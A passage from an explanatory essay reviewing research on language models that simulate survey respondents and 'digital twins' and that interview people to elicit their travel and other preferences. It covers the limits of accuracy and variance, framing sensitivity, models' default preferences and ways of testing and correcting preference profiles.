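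In *Multi-dimensional Bias in Modeling Multi-dimensional Preferences*, Hung, Midha and colleagues (2026) repeated six published conjoint studies on political subjects such as immigration and housing, using GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, two Llama models and Gemini 2.5 Flash to simulate the respondents. Each simulated respondent had the demographic details of a real one and saw the same options. The simulations often matched how frequently people chose each feature, and sometimes whether a feature made an option more or less popular. They did poorly on the size of the effects, differences between groups, whole combinations of features and individual choices.

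Hung and colleagues note that the models may have seen the published results in training, so even the matches could make them look better than they are. The study also doesn't show what the most advanced models can do, because the researchers avoided those models, both for their cost and because they might reason at length instead of answering as people do.

Predictions about individuals can look much better. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) describes two projects that built "digital twins", which are language models supplied with detailed information about one person:

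- Park and colleagues based theirs on two-hour interviews and survey answers. The twins' accuracy on a general social survey was 86% of the accuracy with which people reproduced their own answers two weeks later, compared with 74% for models that knew only demographic details. On economic games, twins reached 66%.
- A second project surveyed 2,058 people. Its twins were right about 72% of the time, or 88% of people's own consistency.

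These figures suggest that a detailed interview can add something, at least for attitudes that surveys measure. But a twin, like a reward model, can score well by always predicting the majority's choice. If 80% of travellers want an aisle seat and travellers repeat their own answers 90% of the time, a model that always predicts the aisle scores 0.80/0.90, or 89% of their consistency, but identifies none of the travellers who want a window.

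Correlation better measures whether a model can tell people apart. In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (2025), the twins' answers had an average correlation of only 0.20 with those of the people they represented, and the twins were only modestly more accurate than the same language model without the personal details. In *Item-Mean Surrogates* (2026), Su and colleagues similarly found that adding more information about a person mostly led the model to reproduce the average answer to each question. *When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?* (2026) warns that agreement on averages does not establish that individual answers or patterns within groups are right.

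Simulated answers also tend to vary too little, as Su and colleagues note in their review of research on digital twins. For a health-state value set, this could make the average look far more certain than it is. Real people's values for a poor health state had a standard deviation of about 0.6. If a model's simulated values had a standard deviation of only 0.2, the standard error for 100 respondents would fall from 0.06 to 0.02 without the researchers learning any more about the public.

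The results can also change with the wording of a question, the language model or its settings. *Valuing Time in Silicon* cites evidence that models are sensitive to how a choice is framed, and Hung and colleagues found that results were unstable from one model to another. If a researcher tries several combinations of wording, model and settings and publishes the one whose results look most human, the resemblance may be due to chance.

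Simulation may be more useful as a supplement to surveys. *Agentic Economic Modeling* proposes surveying about 10% of the usual number of people and simulating the rest with versions of Alibaba's Qwen3 model tuned on human answers. The simulated answers can then be checked against the real ones. Advising individuals requires greater accuracy. In *Can Large Language Models Simulate Human Responses?* (2025), the best model, DeepSeek-R1, correctly predicted 77% of choices in a survey about home heating, which the researchers considered insufficient for practical use.

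### Is the bottleneck gone?

Language models have made real progress on the knowledge acquisition bottleneck. Wellman thought his program's most serious fault was that the user had to supply the attributes, whereas OPEN gets a list of them from GPT-4 in one step. If airlines begin to offer internet access, a model could propose levels for this new attribute, suggest that access matters more on long flights and write the questions for travellers. An expert could then correct the draft instead of starting from nothing.

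But the model can't determine how much this traveller cares about internet access unless she says so or her past choices reveal it. If she says nothing, it may fill the gap with a typical answer that looks as personal as the rest. For example, in Su and colleagues' results, GPT-5 was right 43.1% of the time with the interview transcript and 43.0% without it on the questions where Claude Opus 5.5 had found relevant material in the interviews. GPT-5's correct predictions evidently came from information it already had before the interview.

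The typical answer may reflect the model's own default rather than people's preferences. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) studies models that must choose an investment with a single token, the unit of text a model produces. The model gives each option a score, and its choice probabilities depend on the scores as they do in the logistic choice model. The researchers can therefore estimate the utility function that its choices imply. To check the method, they trained an open model to have two known levels of risk aversion and recovered both accurately. If a client doesn't mention risk, a model that chooses for him may apply its own default level of risk aversion. The paper leaves open whether this default persists when a model reasons at length before answering.

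Preferences borrowed from other people can still be useful, as they were for the women choosing prenatal tests. A company can check whether a model has learned anything about a particular traveller by replacing her transcript with another traveller's. If the model's predictions about her are just as good, they don't depend on what she said.

The model's questions may also influence her answers, especially if she is working out her preferences during the interview. Li and colleagues looked for this and found no effect. People interviewed by GPT-4 said yes to the test questions about as often as people who had written their own descriptions. But this comparison would not detect the influence if the interviews pushed some people towards yes and as many towards no.

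A more ordinary risk is that a language model will write bad questions. In *Exploring LLMs for Automated Generation and Adaptation of Questionnaires* (2025), an expert complained that some questions prepared with a model's help asked about two things at once, and a participant found some wording a little leading. Models may also favour certain topics, and a topic that the interviewer never raises may get no weight in the resulting preference model. *On Open-Ended Information Seeking for Information Elicitation Agents* (2026) simulated 30,000 interview steps to study how models' preferences for information affect the breadth and depth of an interview. In Handa and colleagues' study, one person interviewed by GPT-4 felt that it ignored much of the input, "as though it had its own 'agenda'".

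Newer models may ask better questions. *Ask, Relax, or Act?* (2026) tests GPT-6 Astra, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on over a thousand tasks each, in which the stated preferences may not determine the right action. Such tasks can test whether a model detects that a preference is missing, but only the person can supply it.

The traveller can correct mistakes more easily if the system keeps an explicit record of her preferences. *Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning* (2026) includes an interviewer that ends by listing each preference with a description, a value from 1 to 5 and supporting evidence. Anyone can read such a profile, but an importance rating, like any weight without a range, doesn't specify a trade-off. A price rating of 5 doesn't show whether she would pay $20 or $200 to avoid a connection. The supporting evidence also needs checking. In Su and colleagues'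 experiment, GPT-5 backed its predictions with quotations from the interviews, yet those interviews had not made it reliably more accurate.

A record of numerical weights and rules, like GUIDE's, is easier to test. A traveller could see that the program values her time at $50 an hour and change the figure to $90. GUIDE also stores every answer and treats rules from the survey separately from rules the client stated. If the flight company did the same, the traveller could see which parts of her profile describe other people and correct those first.
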